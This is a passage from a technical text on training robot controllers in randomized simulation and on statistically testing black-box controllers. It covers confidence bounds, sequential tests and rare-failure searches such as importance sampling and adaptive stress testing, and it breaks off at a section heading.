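Such training now takes less computation. *DeXtreme* (2022) used automatic randomization to train a camera-guided controller for a four-fingered hand in 60 hours. The controller averaged 23.1 block rotations per trial, with trials capped at 50, but this result isn't directly comparable with earlier ones because the hand was different. The computation required also depends on the training algorithm. When Seo and colleagues applied pushes more frequently, PPO struggled, but two newer algorithms still learned quickly.

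### A quadruped that did not need randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found that randomizing the physics was neither necessary nor sufficient for training controllers that work on the real Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. They trained controllers on one fixed model of the robot, and these worked on the real machine without adaptation. The gaits included trotting, in which diagonal legs move together, and pacing, in which legs on the same side move together.

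To find the limits of these controllers, the team increased one difficulty at a time until the robot could no longer stay up for 10 seconds. The simulated figures in the table are averages over three controllers per gait. On the real robot, the team tested only one controller per gait, to avoid damage.

| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
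| Lowest joint stiffness (normally 40 N·m/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Longest delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Strongest sideways push | 50 N | not measured | 43 N | not measured |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Steepest descent | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The controllers transferred because they could handle errors well above those expected. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the real delay is usually below 4 milliseconds. Training also included some disturbance, because the learning algorithm added random exploration to every action.

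However, the simulator predicted the limits themselves poorly. The pacing robot carried about 20 kilograms in simulation and 8 in reality, and both gaits failed on much gentler climbs than expected. In the simulated mass test, the team made the body heavier, while on the real robot they put a box of bricks on top, which also raised the centre of mass. This may explain some of the difference in pacing, although trotting showed no such gap.

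An earlier project with the same robot had needed further adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their controllers received an estimate of the body's velocity, and they used soft joints. Each joint produces a torque of

τ = k_p (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

where k_p is the stiffness and k_d the damping. Suppose a foot lands early and the ground holds a joint 0.1 radians short of its target. With k_p = 40, the first term gives a torque of 4 newton-metres, so the leg yields. With k_p = 160, it gives 16, and the leg pushes hard against the ground. The earlier project had used 220.

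When Xie and colleagues removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. With a stiffness of 160, the trotting robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked its feet backward. Randomized training fixed neither problem, though it varied mass by 20 per cent, inertia by 50 per cent, stiffness by 20 newton-metres per radian and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. Adding sideways pushes during training did not make up for the missing velocity estimate either.

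In simulation, randomization increased the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds for pacing without the velocity estimate and from 17 to 41 for the stiff trot. But it reduced the load the same pacing controllers could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities, and the push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. It also reduced the original trotting design's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

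Varying a single quantity worked better. A controller trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other variation, tolerated 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend varying only the quantities that tests show to be a problem. They expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping, which they did not test.

### Recent comparisons in simulation

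In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two controllers for a simulated drone to balance a pendulum upright. One trained with fixed values for the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times. The other trained with those values varied by up to 10 per cent and redrawn every 10 episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized values, the fixed-value controller earned a mean reward of 440 and the randomized controller 643. During training, the randomized controller had scored slightly lower, at 398 against 428.

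Luck in training probably does not explain a difference of 46 per cent. When the team repeated a simpler hovering task with five random seeds, the final returns had a standard deviation of only 7 per cent. But the test used the kind of variation the randomized controller had trained on, so it shows robustness to that variation, not transfer to a real drone. The team's successful flights on hardware used a separate path-following controller, which the team did not compare with one trained without randomization.

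The effect is much larger when the system relies on cameras. *VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid that walks using camera images, under random lighting and camera settings. After training with no visual variation, it succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Varying the cameras during training raised this to 48 per cent, varying the lighting to 87 per cent and varying both to 90 per cent, so lighting accounted for nearly all of the gain.

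*ARSTAG* (2026) reports both a benefit and a drawback of randomization for a simulated arm that grasps a screw. Leaving varied backgrounds out of the training data raised success from 72.5 to 87.5 per cent when the test background did not vary, but lowered it from 77.5 per cent to zero when it did. Leaving out variation in delay and arm movement lowered success only from 77.5 to 72.5 per cent in tests that included such variation. A network can learn to depend completely on a familiar background, but it has a chance to correct small errors in movement.

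### Recent comparisons on hardware

In several recent projects, the unrandomized controller performed well in simulation but failed on the real machine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports on a controller trained and tested with all randomization and noise switched off. It survived 95 per cent of simulated runs at one level of difficulty, compared with 91 and 94 per cent for two randomized controllers. On the real bicycle, strong vibrations made the unrandomized controller fall immediately.

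*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) reports a similar reversal for a car that drifts in figures of eight. In 100 simulated trials, the controller trained with every kind of variation succeeded 75 times, and the one trained without random disturbances succeeded 80 times, a difference well within chance. But only the fully randomized controller worked on the real car. Varying the starting positions and speeds did matter in simulation, where success dropped to 46 per cent without it.

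*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) measured the properties of two racing drones of different sizes and trained controllers with those values varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The controllers trained with no variation failed to transfer. Among the rest, more variation made them more robust but slower. A single controller trained to fly both drones was slightly slower than the ones tuned to each drone.

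*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* reports tests on a pole hinged to a motorised cart. A controller trained in an accurate model without randomization kept the real pole balanced, even after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. Another controller, trained similarly but to swing the pole up from hanging, worked in simulation. On the same real cart, it reversed the motor voltage so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds.

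The team then added a filter that moved the voltage only a thirtieth of the way toward each new command, 100 times a second. They tried several swing-up controllers with the filter, and the only one that worked on the real cart had been trained with three motor constants varied by up to 5 per cent. Controllers trained with no variation failed, and so did those trained with either four quantities or all of them varied by 10 per cent.

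Under the heaviest simulated noise, the successful controller swung the pole up in all 100 trials. Two unrandomized controllers succeeded in 83 and 82, and the best controller with broader variation succeeded in 88. Introducing the variation gradually also mattered, because the controller never succeeded in simulation when four quantities were varied by the full 10 per cent from the start. The successful controller differed from the others in both the number of quantities varied and the size of the ranges, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

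*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that camera-guided robot arms trained on unvaried images had low success rates in the real world. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting, background or table clutter. Randomizing the background or camera position again for every image, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by a further 3 to 8 per cent. Unlike changing an object's size, changing the background mid-episode cannot break the simulated physics.

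### Better models and better control

Accurate measurement can sometimes replace random variation. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), researchers moved a robot's legs in the air for about 20 seconds and recorded only the joint angles. They then searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced the recording. These were the friction, damping, motor inertia and sensor offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. Three different quadrupeds walked at the first attempt using controllers trained in the fitted simulators without randomized dynamics. One of them, an ANYmal, covered 4.12 kilometres on a running track.

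The racing drones also had measured models, but these were not enough. A drone flying near its limits has little margin for effects its model leaves out, while a walking robot can often recover at its next step. Similarly, the accurate cart-pole model was good enough to balance the pole near upright, but not for the much larger movements of the swing-up. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important quantities first, then randomizing the remaining uncertainty.

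Neither measurement nor variation can supply information that the controller needs but does not receive. The Laikago without a velocity estimate is one example, and the real robot hand that rotates objects in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) is another. The hand averaged 25.1 successful rotations in a row with contact sensing and 1.1 without it. The format of the data also mattered, as the average fell to 2.9 when the team described the object's orientation with a quaternion (four numbers) instead of the six numbers they had chosen. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so nearly identical orientations can produce very different inputs.

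### When variation only adds caution

Wider ranges tend to help up to a point. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real arm had to put a banana on a plate, with 10 trials per setting and the banana always starting within a 10-centimetre window. The best of the five models tested succeeded once after training with the banana in one place and three times after training with the same 10-centimetre window. Ranges of 15, 20 and 30 centimetres gave four, five and four successes. The wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, up to 2,700 instead of 300, so position alone may not explain the gains, and the decline at 30 centimetres is a single trial.

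*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared narrow, medium and wide randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium and 0.27 with wide. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) found that wide ranges made legged robots cautious even when their controllers could estimate the domain from recent movement. It proposes adapting the controller afterwards to one particular target, such as a robot carrying 15 kilograms.

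The caution that randomization produces is worthwhile if it helps the robot survive conditions it will meet, but it only hurts performance if the controller could already handle them. The Laikago's trotting controller tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds on the real robot, where the actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so training for longer delays could not help it in normal use. Earlier researchers had found that they did need to randomize the delay for the Minitaur, a quadruped with significant delay in its control loop.

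## Testing a black-box component with random trials

A controller that fails more than a quarter of the time could still succeed in ten trials out of ten. A table of confidence intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 72 to 100 per cent as the range of success rates compatible with that result. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, which narrows the range, and the range can be calculated without knowing how the component works.

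### The test loop

1. Freeze the component, including its weights, software version and settings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that changing how often a controller acts, or how many past observations it receives, creates a different system to evaluate.
2. State the requirement, including what counts as a failure if a run ends early. A robot that falls over at once never hits anyone, so a rule about collisions alone would pass it.
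3. State the distribution of conditions and draw one set from it, such as the domain parameters, starting position and disturbances. (Whether this distribution resembles the real world is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)
4. Run the component from a clean start, so that nothing carries over from the previous run.
5. Score the run against the requirement.
6. Record the random seed and the simulator version, so that an engineer can replay any failure. Some simulators do not repeat a run exactly, so it is safer to save a recording of each failed run as well.
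7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a number of trials fixed in advance, and count the failures.

If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, every trial has the same failure probability p. The number of failures k in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, as if the tester had tossed a biased coin n times:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. The formula contains nothing about the component except p. A ten-line rule and a network with a billion weights therefore need the same number of trials, and so do simulators with 5 and 500 random parameters.

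*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for buyers whose vendor protects its intellectual property by supplying the controller only as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can send observations and receive actions, which is enough to run the control loop. With a remote service, the vendor could change the controller during the test. If the controller involves no randomness, the buyer can check whether it has changed by resending some earlier observations and comparing the actions.

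### Scoring a run

Counting failures ignores how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, can turn a requirement into a score that includes this. Suppose a robot must keep 2 metres away from people throughout a 60-second run. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest person at time t, the rule is

always, for t from 0 to 60: d(t) ≥ 2

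The *robustness* of a run, written ρ (rho), is the margin by which it satisfies or breaks the rule. Here it is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2)

A robot that comes no closer than 2.6 metres scores 0.6, and one that comes as close as 1.7 metres scores −0.3. A score of zero means the robot came exactly to the 2-metre limit.

An "eventually" rule is scored by the largest margin over time instead of the smallest, and two rules joined by "and" get the smaller of their two scores. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) required simulated wheeled robots to stay at least 0.15 metres apart for 30 seconds and to come within 0.1 metres of their goals at some point. If the smallest distance between any two robots is 0.20 metres, the separation margin is 0.05. If every robot gets within 0.03 metres of its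 goal, the arrival margin is at least 0.07, so the run scores 0.05.

A score that combines several rules can mix units. A robot that comes 0.3 metres too close and arrives 2 seconds late scores −2, the lower of −0.3 and −2, and it would score the same if it had kept its distance. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling each quantity by its range, but testers may not know the range in advance.

The score for the 2-metre rule also ignores duration, so half a second at 1.7 metres counts the same as a minute. An engineer who would accept a brief intrusion can write a different rule, for example that whenever d drops below 2, it must return to 2 within one second. The simulator's time step also affects the score. If a robot and a person approach each other at 10 metres per second and the simulator records the distance every 0.1 seconds, the true closest approach can be half a metre less than the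 closest reading.

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose in *ROVER* that regulators use such scores to examine controllers whose internal workings they cannot inspect. In a racing game, the researchers scored 100 runs of a controller and used the results to guide its retraining. After retraining, runs satisfied the six rules more often on average across the game and a navigation task. Because those rules had guided the retraining, the improvement shows that the feedback worked but not that the controller would do well under other rules.

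### From a count to a failure probability

Suppose a component completes 300 trials without failing. A component with failure probability p does this with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 per cent if p is 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes a clean result exactly 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure probability is therefore at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a tester who used the method on many components would set the bound too low for at most 5 per cent of them.

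If a component completes n random trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. The exact bound is 13.9 per cent after 20 trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. Showing that a component fails less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without a failure. The next section covers methods for failures this rare.

Requiring a clean result rejects many good components. One with a failure probability of 0.5 per cent, half the limit in this example, gets through 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A longer test can allow some failures. GS and colleagues calculated how many trials it takes to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 5 per cent:

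| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a component is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show that it is below it.

If a component fails in 5 of 200 trials, its estimated failure probability is 2.5 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson method puts a 95 per cent interval around this estimate by excluding values of the true failure probability, p, that would make the result too unlikely. If p were 5.7 per cent, 5 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if p were 0.8 per cent, 5 or more would be equally unlikely. The interval therefore runs from 0.8 to 5.7 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever p and the number of trials are.

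The Wilson interval is easier to calculate by hand. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 failures in 200 this is (0.0346 ± 0.0237) / 1.0192, or 1.1 to 5.7 per cent. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.3 to 4.7 per cent. GS and colleagues reject it because it contains the true value far too rarely when p is close to 0 or 1. Its width is zero after any test with no failures, even one of only three trials.

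### How many trials to plan

A tester may want to guarantee a certain precision before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed failure rate is off by ε or more:

P( |k/n − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4

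so the test needs 18,445 trials. Halving the permitted error would take four times as many.

This number is large because it must be enough for any p, including 50 per cent, where results vary most. If p were known to be about 2.5 per cent, roughly 940 trials would give the same precision. The tester does not know p beforehand, but a requirement stated as an upper limit, as in the table above, seldom needs such a precise estimate.

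Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the average of any score with a known range, but a wide range can make the bound useless. GS and colleagues ran one simulated car controller 10,000 times and found a mean return of 23.35, but their lower bound on the true mean was −276.64. Under their formula, this implies that they assumed a range of about 20,000 for the return, which is many times larger than the differences between their controllers on that task.

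### The worst score seen

With a robustness score for each run, the tester can ask how much of the distribution is worse than the worst run so far. Consider the worst 1 per cent of the distribution. A random trial avoids it with probability 0.99, and N trials all avoid it with probability 0.99ᴺ. If even one trial lands in it, at most 1 per cent of the distribution is worse than the worst score seen. For 95 per cent confidence, 0.99ᴺ must be at most 0.05:

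N ≥ ln(1/0.05) / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 298.1

So 299 trials are enough. If the worst robustness among them is 0.4 under the 2-metre rule, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the robot comes closer than 2.4 metres in at most 1 per cent of runs. The bound does not limit how much closer the robot comes in those runs.

Akella and colleagues checked a bound of this kind with three simulated robots. They wanted to establish, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, that at most 2.75 per cent of runs would score below the worst one seen. This takes 496 trials, and they ran 500. The worst score was 0.0103, so every run met the requirement. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13 per cent scored lower. The bound also held in all 50 repetitions of the experiment, but the lowest score in one of them was −2.26, a clear failure. Serious failures can therefore be missed in 500 successful runs without contradicting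 the bound. 500 trials were also enough with six robots, which gave the simulator twice as many quantities to vary.

The calculations behind both sample sizes, 18,445 and 299, entered engineering through robust control, which deals with machines whose parameters are uncertain. Engineers had tried to prove that a controller works for every possible value. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) explains that many such problems are NP-hard, so computing an exact answer can take far too long. Stengel and Ryan had already estimated the probability of instability from random draws when Tempo, Bai and Dabbene published explicit bounds in 1996 on how many draws are necessary. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) restates the worst-score bound from this line of work.

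Hoeffding's inequality dates from 1963. Vidyasagar used inequalities of this type, together with statistical learning theory, to choose controllers by random sampling, and Tempo, Calafiore and Dabbene's textbook on randomized algorithms for uncertain systems covers both kinds of bound. Choosing a controller takes more trials than testing one, because the best of many candidates on a finite sample probably did well partly by chance, as with the simulation optimization bias. To estimate the failure probabilities of 100 candidates all to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, the 0.05 in Hoeffding's formula becomes 0.0005, which raises the number of trials only from 18,445 to 41,471.

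### Comparing two components

If two components run under different random conditions, one of them may simply get the harder draws. Running both under the same conditions removes this source of luck. Suppose components A and B each run under the same 200 conditions, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 179 | 1 |
| A fails | 11 | 9 |

Component A failed 20 of its 200 trials and component B failed 10. If they had run under separately drawn conditions, two equally reliable components would differ by at least this much about 9 per cent of the time. But they ran under the same conditions, so the 188 draws on which both passed or both failed do not help to tell them apart. Only one component failed on each of the other 12 draws, and 11 of those failures were A's. If the components were equally reliable, each failure would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and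 a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Comparing separate confidence intervals would miss this result because the intervals overlap, at about 6 to 15 per cent for A and 2 to 9 per cent for B. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot controllers, avoids such comparisons because they tend to have less statistical power than a direct test.

Two runs with the same seed can still have different conditions. If a controller draws random numbers from the same stream as the simulator, it can change every later gust or sensor error. Giving each source of randomness its own stream prevents this.

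On hardware, people have to recreate the starting conditions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports tests at the Toyota Research Institute that compared robot-arm controllers trained on many tasks with controllers trained on one. The operator arranged the objects to match an image overlaid on the camera view, then ran every controller from that arrangement in random order before setting up the next. Operators did not know which controller they were running, so their expectations could not influence the scoring. Each controller ran 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation, where shared seeds fixed the starting conditions.

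After further training on each of 16 simulated training tasks, the multi-task controllers performed significantly better than the single-task ones on 3 tasks and significantly worse on 1. Under altered conditions, they performed better on 10 and significantly worse on 1.

Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. *AnyRank* reports that robot evaluations usually use 20 to 30 hardware trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites an example with 20 trials per controller and an 18-point difference in success, where there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the controller with the lower score was better.

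### Looking at the results early

The fixed-size bounds above all assume that the tester does not use the results to decide when to stop. GS and colleagues suggest saving time by adding trials only while a pass still seems possible, but this weakens the guarantee if done carelessly. Suppose a tester passes a component if it has no failures in 45 trials, and otherwise keeps adding trials and passes it if it has at most one failure in 77, two in 105, three in 132 or five in 184. Each of these limits comes from GS and colleagues' calculation and is sound by itself. A component with a failure probability just above 5 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of passing at the first check, but about a 22 per cent chance of passing at one of the five.

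The same problem arises when engineers repair a component and retest it. Alamo and colleagues keep the total chance of a wrong pass below a fixed limit by allowing each successive round a smaller share of that chance. With a failure limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence overall, their formula requires 350 clean trials in the first round, 488 in the second and 570 in the third. They draw new conditions for each round. Reusing the earlier ones would break the guarantee, because the repair may work only for those conditions.

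Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, showed that Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, exceeds its 5 per cent error limit if the tester repeats it as results arrive. Their method, STEP, spreads the permitted error over a maximum number of trials set in advance. Two versions of a towel-folding controller succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials each, and with STEP the tester could have stopped after 19 trials of each. For two other controllers, with success rates of 68 and 76 per cent, the test was still inconclusive after 100 trials of each.

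Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their method keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates X according to

X ← X · (1 + w(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The method adjusts w after each pair, using the results so far, but always sets it before seeing the next pair. When X reaches 20, the tester concludes that B is better. If B is in fact no better than A, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. If w stayed at 0.5, each clear win for B would multiply X by 1.5, so eight wins in a row would be enough.

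Graded scores can save many trials because partial progress also counts as evidence. On five hardware tasks, a fixed-size comparison took 500 runs in total. STEP, which uses only success or failure, would have taken 376, and the new method, which uses partial credit, would have taken 286. In simulation, the corresponding totals were 2,000, 1,280 and 598.

### Trials that are not independent

Sequential tests do not help if the trials depend on one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, does not reset the scene between jobs, so a part dropped in one job may still be in the way during the next. It recommends treating whole runs as the unit of analysis, or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

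Suppose a robot completes 300 jobs without failure, in 30 runs of 10 jobs each. If the jobs were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability would be 1 per cent. If all the jobs in a run always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to only 30 independent trials and the bound would be 9.5 per cent. Most cases lie in between, and estimating the bound for them requires data on how much results vary from run to run.

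*Physical AI* points out that trials on real robots can also be correlated because they share an operator, a physical setup or a long period of continuous operation. In simulation, a common cause of correlation is reusing a few scenes. A thousand trials on ten randomly generated floors measure performance on those ten floors very precisely, but they include only ten draws from the distribution of floors.

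### Ten thousand runs per setting

GS and colleagues applied their method to controllers for three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" that had to run, and a car and a simpler point-shaped robot that each had to reach a goal. For each robot, they trained one controller with each of four algorithms, then froze each controller and ran it 10,000 times in each test setting. Every run began from a new random state with new noise. A run failed if the robot did not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeded 100. A controller passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5 per cent. The overall confidence was 90 per cent, and the permitted 10 per cent error was divided among the 9 or 12 settings in each group.

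Counting safety violations as well as task failures made a large difference. One ant controller failed its task in 1.46 per cent of runs but broke the safety limit in 99.78 per cent. Another, trained by a version of the same algorithm that penalizes safety costs, failed in 0.81 per cent of runs overall and passed because the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.04 per cent.

The car controller trained with safety penalties failed in 4.60 per cent of runs, which was below the limit, but GS and colleagues rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent. If they had planned to test only this setting, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the controller would have passed.

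They then varied the car's physical parameters from run to run:

| Variation in physical parameters | Failed runs | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59% | 5.12% | Fail |
| 10% | 4.77% | 5.30% | Fail |
| 25% | 4.31% | 4.82% | Pass |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.81% | Fail |

GS and colleagues interpret the pass as tolerance to some variation. But if the true failure probabilities at 10 and 25 per cent variation were equal, a difference at least as large as the one between 4.77 and 4.31 per cent would occur about one time in eight. The controller probably is close to the limit at all of the first three levels and passed at one of them by chance. Normally distributed sensor noise, scaled to 5 per cent of each sensor's range, raised the car's failure rate from 4.60 to 74.06 per cent, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

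The results also depended heavily on the safety limit. For the ant controller that passed, GS and colleagues averaged the upper bounds over nine settings with small disturbances to its observations and actions. The average bound was 3.2 per cent with the limit at 100, 37.6 per cent at 50, and 79.5 per cent at 25, the cost limit used in training.

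## Searching for rare failures

Suppose a drone crashes only when a gust from the left is stronger than 4, on a scale where sideways gusts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and gusts from the right are negative. Its failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. To estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error of ε, a tester needs about

N = (1 − p) / (p ε²)

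plain random trials. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 3.2 million trials, of which about 100 end in a crash. If each run takes one second, one computer needs more than five weeks.

### Sampling around the failures

The tester can instead draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half of the trials crash. To correct for this, each crash gets a weight, which is the density of its gust z under the real distribution divided by its density under the shifted one:

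w(z) = exp(−z²/2) / exp(−(z − 4)²/2)

Since (z − 4)² = z² − 8z + 16, the z² terms cancel and leave

w(z) = exp(8 − 4z)

A crash in a gust of 4 counts as 0.00034 of a crash, and one in a gust of 5 as 0.000006. The tester estimates the failure probability by adding these weights and dividing by the number of trials. This method, *importance sampling*, gives the right answer on average because each weight exactly offsets the tester's oversampling of that gust.

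The average of the squared weights, counting trials without a crash as zero, is e¹⁶ · P(Z > 8), or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting p² gives a single-trial variance of about 4.5p². A relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes 4.5 / 0.1², or about 450 trials. The centre does not have to be exactly right, since centring the gusts on 2 would take about 5,300 trials and centring them on 6 about 3,200.

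Missing a whole kind of failure is much more serious. Suppose the drone also crashes in gusts from the right, below −4, which doubles its failure probability. A draw centred on 4 falls below −4 less than once in a thousand trillion trials, so the 450 trials would almost certainly miss these crashes and give half the true probability, still with a calculated error of about 10 per cent. The method remains correct on average only because a crash sampled at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a poor sampling distribution, but no crash in this sample would have one.

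Their survey separates three tasks, which can be illustrated with the original drone, which crashes only in gusts from the left. The first, falsification, is to find any failure, so a gust of 7 is enough. The second is to find the most likely failure, which is a gust just above 4, about 15 million times as likely as one near 7. The third is to estimate the probability of failure, which is 3.2 in 100,000. All three are easy for one gust with a known limit, but a real test may involve hundreds of numbers, and the tester does not know which combinations cause a failure.

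### Looking for any failure

Falsification usually relies on a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure, such as the robustness score in the previous section. One of the methods in the survey, simulated annealing, uses the score like this:

1. Pick a random sequence of disturbances x, run the system under test and calculate the score c(x).
2. Make a small random change to the sequence to get x′, and run the system again.
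3. If x′ breaks the requirement, stop and report it.
4. If the score fell, continue from x′. If it rose, continue from x′ with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))), and otherwise go back to x.
5. Return to step 2, gradually raising β.

If the robot that has to stay 2 metres away from people scores 0.6 in one run and 0.7 in a changed version, the change has moved the search slightly further from a failure. The search accepts this change 37 per cent of the time with β = 10 and less than 1 per cent of the time with β = 50. Accepting some worse runs early on helps the search escape from sequences that no small change can improve.

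Random changes can also break limits on the disturbances, such as a maximum wind speed. A variant called hit-and-run picks a random direction of change, works out how far the sequence can move that way within the limits, and picks a random distance in that range.

The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Two possible gusts at each of 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ sequences. If the tester can see the simulator's state, a path-planning method can reuse parts of earlier runs. The rapidly exploring random tree algorithm, for example, picks a target state at random, finds the nearest state reached so far and tries disturbances that move the system toward the target. According to an overview by the Stanford AI Lab, this method found adaptive cruise control failures involving complex movements by the car in front that ordinary sampling would rarely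 produce.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe. Independent random trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure probability, but 2,000 runs of simulated annealing without a failure do not, because each run depends on the ones before it and all of them may fall in a harmless region. Testers can measure how evenly the runs cover the possible disturbances, but a failure can still lie in a gap between them. The Stanford AI Lab overview lists as an open question how confident testers can be after an unsuccessful search.

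A successful search may find a failure that hardly ever happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. A search can nearly always produce a crash like this, and no controller could avoid it.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing avoids much of this problem by taking the probability of the disturbances into account. It trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, while the system under test stays fixed. (In the adversarial training described earlier, the controller learns as well.) The agent's reward is

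- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s,
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure, and
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. Suppose each step is calm with probability 0.9 and gusty with probability 0.1. If three gusts cause a crash, the total reward is 3 log 0.1, or about −6.9, plus the bonus. If two calm steps and one gust also cause a crash, the total is about −2.5 plus the bonus, so training steers the agent towards that run.

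The bonus has to be large enough to make a crash earn more than a near miss. Without it, three calm steps that missed a crash by 2 metres would earn −0.3 − 2 = −2.3, which is more than either crash would earn. With a bonus of 100, both crashes earn far more than any near miss.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program that hid its internal state. The simulator modelled sensors, aircraft and pilots. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search controlled these indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. After each step, the simulator returned only the probability of what had happened, the miss distance and whether there had been a near mid-air collision.

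The search built a tree of seeds, a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start the encounter from the beginning and follow seeds already in the tree, which exactly repeat the start of an earlier run. At each step, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c √(log N / n), where Q is its average total reward from there on, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached this point and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has seldom tried.
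2. From time to time, try a new random seed instead. The more often the search has visited a point, the more seeds it may try there.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the seeds if this is the best run so far.

### Near mid-air collisions

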